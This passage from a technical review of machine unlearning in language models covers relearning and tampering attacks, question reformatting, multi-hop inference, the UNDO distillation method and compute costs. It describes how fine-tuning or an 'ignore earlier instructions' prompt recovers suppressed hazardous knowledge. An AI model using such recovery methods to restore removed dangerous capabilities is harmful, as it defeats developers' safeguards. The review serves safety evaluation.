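| Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 61% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 54% | 1.2 |

Every method that left the model usable lost more than 30 points of its effect to tampering. For six of the eight methods, a single fine-tuning step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points. TAR resisted tampering, but the treated model often had trouble writing fluent text, so Che and colleagues give it little credit.

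Later work has mostly agreed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management (2026)* reports that adversarial fine-tuning has consistently undone the best unlearning methods within dozens of steps, and that the methods that last longer tend to reduce general knowledge and fluency. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE (2026)* describes a relearning test on 11 treated versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The version treated with RMU regained 27 points of accuracy, and the one treated with an adaptive variant of RMU regained 30. Some other versions regained little, but only because the treatment had ruined the whole model or had barely changed it. A low recovery figure therefore can't be interpreted without a score for general ability. The method in *BLADE (2026)* performed much better than the methods it was compared with before relearning, but a single pass of fine-tuning over the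 forget set weakened its unlearning too.

It is less clear whether the fine-tuning data have to resemble the removal target. *Beyond Forgetting (2026)* found that a few samples from the forget set, or on related subjects, fully restored the knowledge in models treated with RMU-like methods, while unrelated samples did not. *Rethinking Benign Relearning (2026)* found that harmless data with no overlap with the target could also restore the knowledge, and attributed this to syntax. The two results are compatible if text on a different subject can still resemble the forget set in form. Either way, a downstream fine-tuner who trains a model on company documents after unlearning should rerun the relearning checks afterwards.

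### Different questions and chains of facts

Unlearned knowledge can sometimes be recovered without changing the weights, by asking for it in a different form. In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) made models unlearn facts about well-known people and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. Training a model to reply that it doesn't know lowered that probability by 58% on direct questions, 34% on fill-in-the-blank questions and only 5% on multiple-choice questions. Gradient ascent lowered it by 49% on fill-in-the-blank questions and 20% on multiple-choice questions. The model answers a multiple-choice question with a letter, and the unlearning had not trained it to make those letters less probable.

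A model can also infer a forgotten fact from others it still knows. If it no longer recalls that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but knows that Arthur Weasley is the father of both, it can work out that they are. Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) built a test for this in *GONE*, using facts from Wikidata, a public database. They unlearned with direct questions only, then asked Llama-3-8B the same things in other words, in reverse, and through chains of two or three facts. On a scale where 1 is complete forgetting, NPO scored 0.64 on direct questions, 0.41 on chains and 0.21 on reversed questions. Gradient ascent scored only 0.24 on direct questions, so its low score on chains is weak evidence about reasoning. Their own method also trains the model to keep facts closely related to the target. It scored 1.00 on both direct questions and chains, and 0.73 on reversed questions, with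 a small loss on other facts.

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, and facts about *Harry Potter* characters. For each model, Wang and colleagues chose the 100 known facts with the most supporting paths, where a path is a set of other facts from which the target follows. The model needs every fact on a path, so a path is only as strong as the fact the model is least confident in, and removing any one fact breaks it. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for a minimum cut, the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every path they had found. Facts the model is more confident in have more weight.

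The table below shows results for gradient ascent. The path score is 1 when every tested path is broken. "Neighbours" is the share of nearby facts on which the model's answer did not change. The last column gives scores on a general reasoning test, on which the untreated models scored 0.90 and 0.81.

| Model | Forget set | Path score | Neighbours | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Targets only | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
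| Qwen | Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Qwen | Targets and the minimum cut | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Gemma | Targets only | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Gemma | Targets and all supporting facts found | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma | Targets and the minimum cut | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.70 |

Removing all the supporting facts destroyed Gemma. The minimum cut avoided that but left many paths open. The path score counts a path as broken once the model gets one of its facts wrong, without testing whether the model would have used the path to derive the target. So real leakage could be lower than the table shows, or higher if the search missed some paths.

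Wang and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters on Qwen instead of all its weights, and these results matter more to small actors. With only the targets in the forget set, the path score for gradient ascent fell from 0.80 to 0.11, and for NPO it was negative, meaning the model had become more confident in the supporting facts. Adding the minimum cut raised the score to 0.79 for gradient ascent but only to 0.34 for NPO. Part of the gap may come from tuning, since the researchers set the learning rate for adapters at only twice the rate for full fine-tuning, and adapters usually need a larger increase. Still, many downstream fine-tuners can afford only adapters, and these results are poor evidence that adapters will work for them.

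### Larger forget sets and repeated requests

Unlearning gets worse as the list of targets grows. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of targets from 50 to 100 and then 200, the average path score across five methods fell from 0.99 to 0.92 and then 0.73. SimNPO's score dropped to 0.49. The researchers think part of the decline came from missing more of the supporting paths for the added targets.

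Unlearning requests handled one at a time damage a model more than one large request. *FIT to Forget (2026)* applied gradient ascent to Llama-3-8B and found that removing everything at once had minimal impact on general performance, whereas accuracy fell rapidly after only 25 requests in sequence. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning (2026)* calls this "cascading degradation". It compared a sequence of requests with the same requests handled independently, matching the amount of forgetting. The sequence still reduced general ability more, and the difference grew with each request. One reason is that real requests often resemble each other, so the model has already lost part of the material when a later request arrives, and unlearning at full strength again removes too much.

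Unlearning can damage retained knowledge within four requests. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning (2026)*, a model unlearned with SimNPO lost 37% of its score on retained knowledge over four consecutive requests to forget news articles. Adding a term that keeps the model's internal representations of forget and retain texts apart cut the loss to 3%, but each round then forgot less than the one before. When the term had 0.3 times that weight, retained knowledge collapsed by the third request, with no warning after the first.

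Several teams have proposed remedies. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning (2026)* used TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors, and removed up to 90% of them in stages. Its method degraded much more slowly than others, some of which collapsed. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections (2026)* reports that two earlier methods built for repeated requests failed to maintain both forgetting and general ability as the requests accumulated. Its own method restricts each update to directions that should not disturb earlier removals, and does better on TOFU and on a test about real people.

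A developer who has to honour deletion requests may also be unable to check that earlier removals still hold, because the data from those requests may be gone. The developer could avoid the cascade by keeping the untreated weights and starting again from them, with all requests so far in one forget set. But that means storing the data people asked the developer to delete, and the forget set keeps growing.

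### Suppression or removal

The argument that unlearning only suppresses knowledge starts from the four objectives, which all reward a change in the model's predictions or in its activations at one layer. None of them measures whether the information is still in the weights. Ren and colleagues accordingly class RMU as a suppression method by design, and gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at removal that may not succeed. The argument also assumes that a model that never had the knowledge would need a lot of training to acquire it. Models that have undergone unlearning, however, recover it in a few steps, sometimes from text that doesn't contain the answers. If the fine-tuning didn't supply the information, it must already have been in the weights.

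Feng and colleagues dispute the last step, because a test can teach the model the knowledge it is meant to detect. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy rose significantly on questions about authors it had not seen, although each question concerns a different person. A prompt can also supply answers. Researchers had used an optimised string of 100 tokens to bring a treated model to about 55% on the WMDP biology questions. Such a string can hold roughly 1,500 bits, and encoding that many correct answers takes about 1,430. The result also depends on the answer format. Some models treated with NPO appeared to recover when the test compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but not when it compared the probabilities of the written-out answers.

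This objection is a good one against many individual tests, but it fails as a defense of unlearning for hazardous biology. *Deep Ignorance* includes a control that most of these experiments lack, models trained on filtered data. Even 10,000 steps of fine-tuning did not bring those models level with an unfiltered one, and sixteen steps on 128 examples can hardly teach more than 10,000 steps did. The untreated Llama in Che and colleagues' table also gained only one point from tampering, so the attacks added little to what it already knew.

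The comparison is less clear for medicine. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of 113 million to about 1 billion parameters on text without most of its medical documents. After fine-tuning on only 100,000 to 130,000 tokens of medical papers, these models predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. Applying RMU to the filtered models increased the number of tokens needed by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. When a filtered model learns this fast, the quick return of knowledge after unlearning is weak evidence that the knowledge was never removed.

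More direct evidence comes from inside a model. *Probe-Geometry Alignment (2026)* edited a small test model to stop it from outputting a secret. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, still detected the secret perfectly, and one to three training steps on the secret brought it back.

Suppression may be all a developer needs if users cannot change the weights. In Che and colleagues' table, the best prompt attack raised the rerouted model's accuracy from 26% to 28%, while tampering raised it to 66%. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense (2026)*, a survey, also considers behavioural suppression adequate, under standard conditions, against people who can only send prompts. Unlearning can therefore protect a model that its lab hosts, provided the lab also controls any fine-tuning service it sells. The choice of method still matters, because ELM's accuracy rose from 24% to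 38% under prompts alone, and Ye and colleagues got answers out of treated models just by changing the question format. A host can use fine-tuning as a cautious test of resistance to prompt attacks, because fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack on 64 of Che and colleagues' 65 models.

Newer methods are designed to make the removal last. *Spectral Unlearning (2026)* keeps the existing objectives but uses an optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole instead of adjusting its entries separately. With NPO as the objective, the model stayed close to one trained only on the retained data, even after fine-tuning on a tenth of the forget set. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning (2026)* resisted relearning better than gradient ascent and NPO but not as well as retraining. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting (2025)* gives an example in which its model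 still did not produce an invented person's birth date after a relearning attack that undid gradient ascent, though one example is weak evidence. These results are encouraging for small sets of records, but none shows that a body of expert knowledge would stay out of a model under determined fine-tuning.

Glarou and Jaggi achieved the largest gain in resistance by intervening during pretraining. Every 50 steps of pretraining on filtered text, they inserted one step of gradient ascent on medical documents that the filter had removed. At 1 billion parameters, the model then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered one, 20 times as many as after filtering alone. That is still only about 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining. The method has to be applied during pretraining, so it doesn't help someone who holds a finished model.

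Defenders of unlearning can also blame poor tuning, and better settings would probably improve many published figures. Che and colleagues tested one model with a small forget set, and the results in *Spectral Unlearning* came from changing the optimiser while keeping the objectives. But attackers can tune as well, and RMU did poorly when Glarou and Jaggi gave the attacker the learning rate and schedule that worked fastest against each model. A developer releasing one treated model also has to choose its settings before knowing how anyone will attack it.

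### Targets that suit unlearning

Unlearning remains reasonable when the target is small and few other facts imply it. A private person's telephone number is a good candidate, because a model can't work it out from the person's town or employer. A family relationship is a worse candidate, because a model may be able to infer it from other relationships. Virology is worse still, because it is broad and hard to separate from the rest of biology.

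The other good reason to use unlearning is urgency. If a hosted model starts reciting someone's medical records, its developer can apply unlearning within days and filter the records out of the next model's training data. The unlearning then only has to hold until the next model replaces this one, and only against users who can send prompts but can't fine-tune. The developer should combine removal requests where possible, since a few larger rounds do less damage to the model than many small ones, and test the result with reworded, reversed and multiple-choice questions. Anyone who plans to publish the weights has to assume that others will fine-tune them and, on current evidence, should not rely on unlearning alone to prevent them from recovering dangerous knowledge.

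## Distilling a new model from an unlearned one

A student distilled from an unlearned teacher starts from random weights and learns only from the teacher's outputs. It can therefore acquire knowledge that unlearning left in the teacher's weights only if those outputs reveal it.

In ordinary pretraining, a model learns from the one token that actually comes next in a document. In distillation, the teacher reads the same document and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, often 50,000 or more, and the student learns to match them all. The usual loss is

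avg[KL(p_T ‖ p_S)]

where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for the next token, and KL is the same measure as in MaxEnt. The student gets more information from each token this way. From "The capital of Australia is", it learns that the teacher considers Canberra very likely and Sydney a plausible mistake. The probabilities can also contain knowledge that seldom appears in the text the teacher writes.

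### Copying a model that never had the knowledge

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested how well a model can unlearn by matching the outputs of a model that never learned the material. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean text, with Korean as the removal target, and another, which they call the oracle, on English alone. The oracle's outputs were the best target an unlearning method could have, because it had never learned Korean. They then trained the bilingual model on text in both languages until its outputs almost exactly matched the oracle's. For comparison, they trained a student with random weights to match the oracle.

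The relearning test fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens. The results use whichever of ten learning rates worked best for the attacker at each point. The formerly bilingual model recovered its Korean quickly, while the oracle and the student that started from random weights learned it slowly, at about the same rate. A second experiment gave the same result with a 300-million-parameter model that had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

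The two students had nearly identical outputs before the attack, so the difference must come from the weights they started with. This is a problem for most of the methods in the previous section, which start from weights that already hold the knowledge. In *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a later personal essay, Lee argues that it may be misguided to look for unlearning that is robust and takes little compute. Lee's reasoning is that the weights that support one capability also support others, so removing it means rebuilding much of the network, which takes a lot of compute. Two experiments on small models can't rule out a robust method that takes little compute, but most relearning results so far suggest there isn't one.

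Relearning speed is an imperfect measure of what a model has lost. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) rescaled some weights of a filtered *Deep Ignorance* model without changing its outputs. The rescaled model then relearned about as well as the unfiltered model in the same number of steps.

### Copying a model that has unlearned

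In practice, a developer has no oracle to copy, and wouldn't need to distil if it had one. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with teachers unlearned using gradient difference, MaxEnt or RMU. They trained students from random weights on the same data as the original models, including the Korean text and the multiplication problems, for the same number of steps. The students generally resisted relearning better than their teachers, and some resisted it nearly as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

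The result depends on how well the teacher has unlearned. MaxEnt produced a good teacher, raising its loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38 and its loss on English only from 4.94 to 4.99. RMU did poorly on arithmetic. Even at the lowest learning rate, it reduced accuracy on addition and subtraction from 88% to 76% and left 23% accuracy on multiplication and division. The student distilled from the RMU teacher relearned quickly.

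A teacher can also seem to have unlearned something and still pass the knowledge to its student. Suppose a company has data centres in two towns and the developer wants the model to forget the one in the first town. The teacher may never name that town, but may still rank both towns among the likely next words in a harmless sentence about the second. The student then learns about both. Lee and colleagues saw a failure of this kind in a small side experiment with children's stories. They made a model unlearn how to tell stories involving trees and distilled it, but the student was vulnerable to relearning. They believe that filtering the stories would have avoided the problem.

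A teacher model can pass on hidden traits through text unrelated to them. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a preference for a particular animal could transfer to students with different initial weights, sizes and architectures, though usually more weakly.

If unlearning makes the teacher produce noise on hazardous text and leaves its other predictions unchanged, distilling from it is much like training on filtered data, and a small classifier might do the filtering just as well. Lee and colleagues reply that a developer can test the teacher and repeat the unlearning until the result is satisfactory, before starting the distillation. With filtering, the developer sees the effect only after training the new model. They also count it as an advantage that unlearning needs very few labelled examples, but this is less decisive, because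 Rathi and Radford needed only a labelled sample to train their filter.

### UNDO: damaging the weights and repairing them

Training a student from random weights can take about as much compute as pretraining. Lee and colleagues therefore designed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which destroys only part of what the old weights contain, leaving less to rebuild.

The developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method and keeps the result as the teacher. The developer then makes a copy and damages every weight in it:

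θ_noised = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

Here θ_unlearned stands for the teacher's weights and N for random numbers of the size used to initialise a new network. α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old weights to replace, and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.2 plus 0.06 times a random number. The student is an undamaged copy of the teacher at α = 0 and keeps none of the old weights at α = 1. If both α and β are 1, the student starts as a new model would.

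Finally, the developer trains the damaged copy to match the undamaged teacher. Lee and colleagues stopped when the student reached 95% of the teacher's performance on the material to be kept, or after one pass through the pretraining data. Distillation is meant to repair the abilities the teacher still shows, but not those it no longer shows.

To measure robustness, they fine-tuned the models on the removal target and calculated

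(P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

where P is each model's performance on the target after this attack. A score of 0 means that UNDO held up no better than unlearning alone, and a score of 1 means that it held up as well as retraining on perfectly filtered data.

Raising α made the models more robust but also lengthened the repair. For Korean, the trade-off between robustness and compute was roughly linear, and even α = 0.2 slowed relearning noticeably. For arithmetic, robustness didn't improve meaningfully until α reached about 0.55. At α = 0.6, the repair took about 35% of the pretraining corpus for language and 20% for arithmetic. β mattered much less, which suggests that robustness depends more on shrinking the old weights than on adding randomness.

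UNDO also resisted fine-tuning better than other methods designed to do so. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights at which small changes have little effect on the outputs, and RepNoise adds noise to the model's internal representations of the target. Both lost much of their effect when the attack grew from 40 steps to 500. UNDIAL, which uses distillation without first damaging the weights, also did worse than UNDO.

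### How to read the 60 to 80% claim

Lee and colleagues report that UNDO, at its strongest setting, matched the robustness of retraining with perfect filtering while using 60 to 80% of the compute and labels on only 0.01% of the pretraining data. A developer who accepts about half that robustness could use roughly 30% of the compute that retraining needs.

These percentages compare numbers of training steps. A distillation step takes more compute than an ordinary one because the teacher also has to process the text, so the real saving is smaller. The percentages also leave out the compute used to train the original model, which is reasonable for a developer who has already trained it but not for one deciding in advance whether to filter.

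The figure for labels covers only the forget and retain sets. UNDO saves a developer most of the labelling, but its distillation step still needs a large amount of ordinary pretraining text, which can be unlabelled.

The ratio may also be different for commercial models. The language models in these experiments learned from only 1 to 2 billion tokens and the arithmetic models from about 100 million. Lee and colleagues were surprised by how long full distillation took, and suggest that they may have undertrained the original models, which would make retraining appear to need unusually little compute. If so, UNDO would compare better with retraining when the models are fully trained. They also expect that labs have faster ways of distilling. There is little evidence yet for either expectation, so the percentages are more useful for comparing settings of α than for planning a budget.

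Even a model that matches a retrained one can be attacked. In the arithmetic experiment, the oracle, which had never seen multiplication or division, reached about 50% accuracy on them after the full attack.

### The weaker result on Gemma

Lee and colleagues then tried UNDO on a model they had not trained, as most people who download a model have not. They used Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model from Google, and the WMDP questions on biology and computer security. The original WMDP texts gave poor results with methods other than RMU, possibly because the forget and retain texts differed in too many ways besides their subject. The researchers had another model rewrite both sets of texts as questions and answers, then applied 90 steps of MaxEnt or RMU.

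The distillation was harder because Google did not publish the 2 trillion tokens it trained Gemma-2-2B on. Lee and colleagues put together a substitute, mostly educational web pages, Wikipedia and synthetic instructions with answers, and distilled on 300 million tokens, 0.015% as many as Google used. With so little text, the model could recover from only slight damage. Guessing would score 25% in the table.

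| α | MMLU after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

At α = 0.6, the setting that had worked well on the small models, Gemma lost everything the exam measures. Lee and colleagues settled for α = 0.25 and β = 0, which shrinks every weight by a quarter and adds no noise. The treated models withstood relearning under several kinds of fine-tuning attack better than models treated with MaxEnt or RMU alone. But they scored 4.88% lower on MMLU on average, and given that loss, UNDO had no clear lead over the other robust methods.

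Lee and colleagues blame the shortage of data and compute, and the table supports that explanation. If a repair at α = 0.6 needs 35% of the corpus for Gemma, as it did for the small language model, it would take 700 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times what they used. Each of their WMDP runs took about seven hours on one H200 processor, so at the same speed the longer run would take nearly two years. A lab can spread such a job over hundreds of processors, but a university group or a small company that has downloaded Gemma often can't, so it has to choose a low α and accept less robustness.

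A company with the full corpus might do much better, as Lee and colleagues expect, but they did not test this. Their good results come from models of at most 300 million parameters, and the knowledge they removed was easy to separate from the rest. Korean is easy to tell apart from English, but hazardous biology shares most of its vocabulary with harmless biology.

### What has followed

As of October 2026, no other team seems to have published a replication of UNDO, and nobody seems to have published a test of it on a frontier model, though a lab may have run one privately. Later papers have used distillation for unlearning, but some train existing weights, which loses the main advantage of distilling into a new model.

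For example, *Divergence Decoding* (2026) uses two smaller models to steer a model away from the forget set during generation. To save the compute of running three models at once, the developer can use the combined system as a teacher and fine-tune the original model to match it on the forget set. But the student starts from weights trained on the material, as the bilingual model did in the Korean experiment, so there is no reason to expect it to resist relearning.

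*DUET* (2026) uses a teacher that refuses because of instructions placed before each question. On questions about *Harry Potter*, these instructions cut the base model's score from 40.0 to 4.5, but a prompt to ignore earlier instructions brought it back to 37.6. Distillation trained the refusals into the student's weights, and the student's score stayed low under the same attack. This is useful protection for a hosted model, but the test provides little evidence about whether the student would resist an attacker who can fine-tune it.

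### Who can distil

Labs that already distil their models have the most to gain. Tang and colleagues note that developers commonly train smaller models on the output probabilities of larger ones, and Google has done this with Gemma. Such a lab already has the teacher's weights, the corpus and a budget for the student. It only has to add an unlearning step, which takes little compute, before distillation and run relearning tests afterwards. According to Lee and colleagues, labs often distil before post-training. The lab would therefore apply unlearning to the pretrained teacher, then check that the post-training data doesn't reintroduce the knowledge.

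Distilling into a smaller model protects that model but not the large one it came from. To remove the knowledge from its largest model, a lab has to train another model of that size, which costs nearly as much as pretraining. Otherwise, it can keep the large model for vetted users and give everyone else the student. The second option fits how labs already sell models of different sizes. However, the main experiments in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* used students of the same size as their teachers, so distillation into a smaller student, which matters most commercially, still needs to be tested.

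Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can also distil it, because they can run it on any text and read its full output probabilities. They don't need the developer's permission to see inside the model, although some licences put conditions on models trained from its outputs. Public corpora can supply the text, but most people lack the compute to process enough of it. A smaller student would need less compute, and the loss of general ability may not matter much to a company that wants the model for one narrow task. A company that wants a cleaned model as good as the original faces the problem Lee and colleagues had with Gemma.

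Customers of a hosted model can't make the teacher unlearn, because they don't have its weights. They could tell it in the prompt to avoid a subject, or filter out the answers they don't want. Lee and colleagues tried something similar in informal experiments, using filtered text to distill from a teacher that hadn't unlearned anything. This worked when the target was Korean but failed on children's stories, because the teacher's predictions on harmless stories were enough for the student to learn what the filter had removed.

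Customers usually don't receive those predictions in full. An interface to a hosted model typically returns text, at most with probabilities for the few most likely tokens, so the student learns less from each answer and needs many more answers. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) illustrate how much the probabilities can add in *Beyond Owls*. They trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, then trained students from the same base model on the teacher's responses to unrelated prompts. The teacher explained 92% of the variation in the network's outputs. A student that saw the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position, with their probabilities, explained 38%, while one that saw only the generated text explained none.

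Training a student on text alone makes it a poorer copy of its teacher, but may also pass on less of what the customer wanted to leave out. Some of that knowledge could still get through, since in another of their experiments a student became better at counting letters after training on its teacher's text about other subjects.

The contract is often the harder obstacle. Providers of hosted models usually forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs, and a general-purpose student is likely to count as one. A narrow model for internal use may be allowed, depending on the contract. Providers also revise their terms often, so a customer should check the current version, and get written permission where the wording is unclear, before paying for millions of answers to train on.

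## What the compute budget decides

An actor who has the text, the weights and permission to train still has to pay for the computing. They can roughly estimate how much they need from just the size of the model and the number of tokens it processes.

### The cost of one token

When a language model reads a token, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so this forward pass costs about 2P FLOPs for a model with P parameters. In training, a backward pass then works out how to adjust each weight, which costs about twice as much. Training on D tokens therefore costs about

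6 · P · D

O'Brien and colleagues start from the same formula but give the backward pass as 2PD, which would make the total 4PD. The 2PD figure is presumably a slip.

Many large models are now mixtures of experts, which contain many specialised subnetworks and use only a few of them for each token. For these models, P is the number of active parameters (those used for a given token), which may be a twentieth of the total.

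Distillation costs more per token because the teacher has to read the text too. The teacher needs only a forward pass, so training a student on T tokens costs

(6 · P_student + 2 · P_teacher) · T

One unlearning pass over a forget set of F tokens and an equal amount of retain text takes 12 · P · F floating-point operations for a model with P parameters. A method that compares the model with a frozen copy of itself adds a forward pass, which can raise the total to 16 · P · F.

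*Deep Ignorance* gives enough detail to convert these operations into H100-hours. For one of its training runs, with 6.86 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens, the formula gives 2.26 × 10²² FLOPs. O'Brien and colleagues measured 3.14 × 10²², or 8.32 FLOPs per parameter per token, mainly because their program saved memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. The run took about 15,632 H100-hours. Excluding the repeated work, each processor did about 400 trillion operations a second, or 41% of its rated maximum. The paper's own figure of 56% includes the repeated work. At 400 trillion operations a second, an H100 does about 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs an hour.

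Prices vary more than speeds. Maiwald and colleagues' cost figures for fine-tuning runs work out to about $4 per H100-hour. The estimates below assume $2 to $4. The lower figure is based on a guess that a customer who rents thousands of processors for months pays about half the hourly rate of someone who rents one for a day. The estimates exclude the cost of staff, failed runs and research.

### Three training runs

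The *Deep Ignorance* model is the smallest of three cases. The next is Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model from a French company. Mistral (2026) lists 1.05 trillion parameters, 52 billion of them active. Reports on the October preview, such as Clubic's *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra*, put the active parameters at 49 billion.

Mistral does not appear to have published the number of training tokens, so any estimate of the training compute has to start from the hardware. Clubic reported that training took two months on about 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Gerke, in *Large 4*, gives the company's own count as 3,800, which comes to about 5.5 million chip-hours. Each chip can do roughly 2,500 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. If Mistral achieved 20 to 40% of that, the run took 1 to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. The low end implies about 32 trillion training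 tokens. The high end implies about 64 trillion, which would be unusually many, so 10²⁵ is the better guess, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

The third case is a frontier lab with a budget of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, the largest public estimate of any model's training compute as of September 2025. Labs rarely publish these figures, and some have probably trained larger models since.

| Training run | FLOPs | H100-hours | Cost at $2 to $4 an hour |
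|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9B research model | 2.3 × 10²² | 15,600 | $31,000 to $63,000 |
| Mistral Large 4 | about 10²⁵ | 6.9 million | $14 to $28 million |
| Frontier run | 5 × 10²⁶ | 350 million | $0.7 to $1.4 billion |

The table uses H100-hours as a common unit. Mistral's chips are newer, so it used fewer hours than the table shows, and a lab that owns its data centres pays different prices. These corrections hardly matter because the gaps between the rows are so large. A well-funded university group could retrain the research model, but few organisations outside the large AI companies could retrain Mistral Large 4.

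### The teacher's share of the bill

Lee and colleagues report that UNDO takes 60 to 80% of the compute of retraining, but they counted training steps, which leaves out the teacher's compute. Including a teacher the same size as the student raises the compute per token from 6P to 8P, so the range becomes 80 to 107% of retraining's compute.

Distillation that uses a fraction r of the tokens needed for retraining takes r · (1 + P_teacher / (3 · P_student)) times as much compute as retraining, where P is the parameter count. When the teacher and student are the same size, this is four-thirds of r, so UNDO saves compute only if the repair takes less than three-quarters of the tokens. Lee and colleagues' weaker setting, which gave about half the robustness for roughly 30% of the steps, still needs only about 40% of retraining's FLOPs.

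The comparison could be more favorable to UNDO if the developer recalculates intermediate results, as O'Brien and colleagues did. Ordinary training then already takes 8.32P per token, so the teacher adds proportionally less, and the range becomes 74 to 99%.

The compute comparison also depends on the size of each step. In the arithmetic experiments, pretraining and distillation steps used equally large batches. In the language experiments, the listed settings give 400 text sequences per processor for a pretraining step and 240 for a distillation step. Unless Lee and colleagues adjusted their step counts for this difference, UNDO could need as little as 48 to 64% of the compute of retraining for language. Until a developer has run the comparison on their own model, 80 to 107% is the safer range to plan with.

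Saving the teacher's outputs does not help much when there is only one student, because the teacher still has to process every token once. The files are also very large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, the outputs for 550 billion tokens would fill 55 petabytes. Keeping only the 32 most likely tokens at each position would cut this to about 100 terabytes, but nobody seems to have tested whether a student trained this way resists relearning as well as one trained on the full outputs. Storage makes more sense for a lab that trains several students on the same text, because the teacher then processes the text only once for all of them.

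The teacher accounts for a larger share of the compute when the student is smaller. If the student has a tenth of the teacher's parameters, each token takes 2.6 floating-point operations per teacher parameter, and the teacher accounts for 77% of them. Distilling such a student takes more than four times as much compute per token as ordinary training on filtered text. A lab may still prefer distillation because the student learns more from each token. But a lab that only wants a small model without hazardous knowledge, and has no other reason to distil, should compare the compute needed for distillation with that needed for filtering.

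### How the size of the target changes the ranking

The compute needed for unlearning depends on how much text the developer processes, which may depend little on the size of the original corpus. To unlearn hazardous biology, Che and colleagues used at most 3,200 passages, or about 1.6 million tokens. An H100 would process that much text with the 6.9-billion-parameter model in less than three minutes. Retraining the model takes over 300,000 times as much compute.

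Removing records can take much more compute, because the developer may have to process every record. Suppose a publisher owns 8% of the training text and wants all of it removed. That share is high for one publisher but realistic for a broad subject, since the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 8.42% of the web documents, many of them harmless. One unlearning pass over the publisher's text and an equal amount of retain text covers 16% of the original corpus. Retraining would cover the 92% that the publisher doesn't own, so the pass uses about 17% as much compute. If the method also runs a frozen copy of the model, the pass uses up to 23%.

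If the target makes up a fraction f of the corpus and the developer makes k passes, unlearning and retraining cost the same when

f = 1 / (1 + 2k)

Unlearning with one pass uses as much compute as retraining when the text to be removed is a third of the corpus. That share falls to 14% with three passes and 9% with five. For the publisher's 8%, unlearning would take nearly six passes to use as much compute as retraining, or a little over four with a frozen copy of the model.

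Those break-even points are too favorable to unlearning, because developers seldom find good settings on the first attempt. Lee and colleagues tried eight learning rates for each method in their language and arithmetic experiments. With MaxEnt at a learning rate of 0.0001, the arithmetic model had 81% accuracy on addition and subtraction, the skills it was supposed to keep. Accuracy was 48% at double that rate and 4.5% at triple. Eight full trials on the publisher's text would take about 139% of the compute needed for retraining. A developer would have to choose the settings on a small sample and hope they worked on the full set, though in earlier experiments unlearning got worse as the forget set grew. Retraining carries less of this risk, because the developer already has settings that worked for the original run.

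The compute needed for distillation hardly depends on what knowledge is being removed, since most of it goes into rebuilding general ability. The last row of the table covers removing a capability, and the row above it covers removing records. The figures in the last row count only operations, not the memory needed to hold the model.

| Strategy | 6.9B model | Mistral Large 4 | Frontier run |
|---|---|---|---|
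| Retraining | $31,000 to $63,000 | $14 to $28 million | $0.7 to $1.4 billion |
| UNDO, strongest setting | $25,000 to $67,000 | $11 to $30 million | $0.6 to $1.5 billion |
| UNDO, about half the robustness | $13,000 to $25,000 | $6 to $11 million | $0.3 to $0.6 billion |
| Unlearning, one pass over 8% of the corpus | $5,000 to $11,000 | $2 to $5 million | $120 to $240 million |
| Unlearning from 3,200 passages | under $1 | about $1 | under $100 |

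The low price in the last row explains why unlearning is so popular despite its poor record in relearning tests, and makes it hard to justify not trying it. But the methods in the table do not all achieve the same result. Someone who releases weights after spending $1 on suppression will usually have to spend much more later, or accept that others can recover the knowledge.

The UNDO figures for the two larger models assume that results from models of at most 300 million parameters also hold for them, and that the developer has suitable text. An outsider applying UNDO to Mistral Large 4 at α = 0.6 would need about 35% of the original number of tokens if the model behaved like the small language model. That comes to around 11 trillion tokens and $6 to $13 million, which is less than retraining would cost but more than most people who download the model can afford.

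### Filtering the next run or retraining the current model

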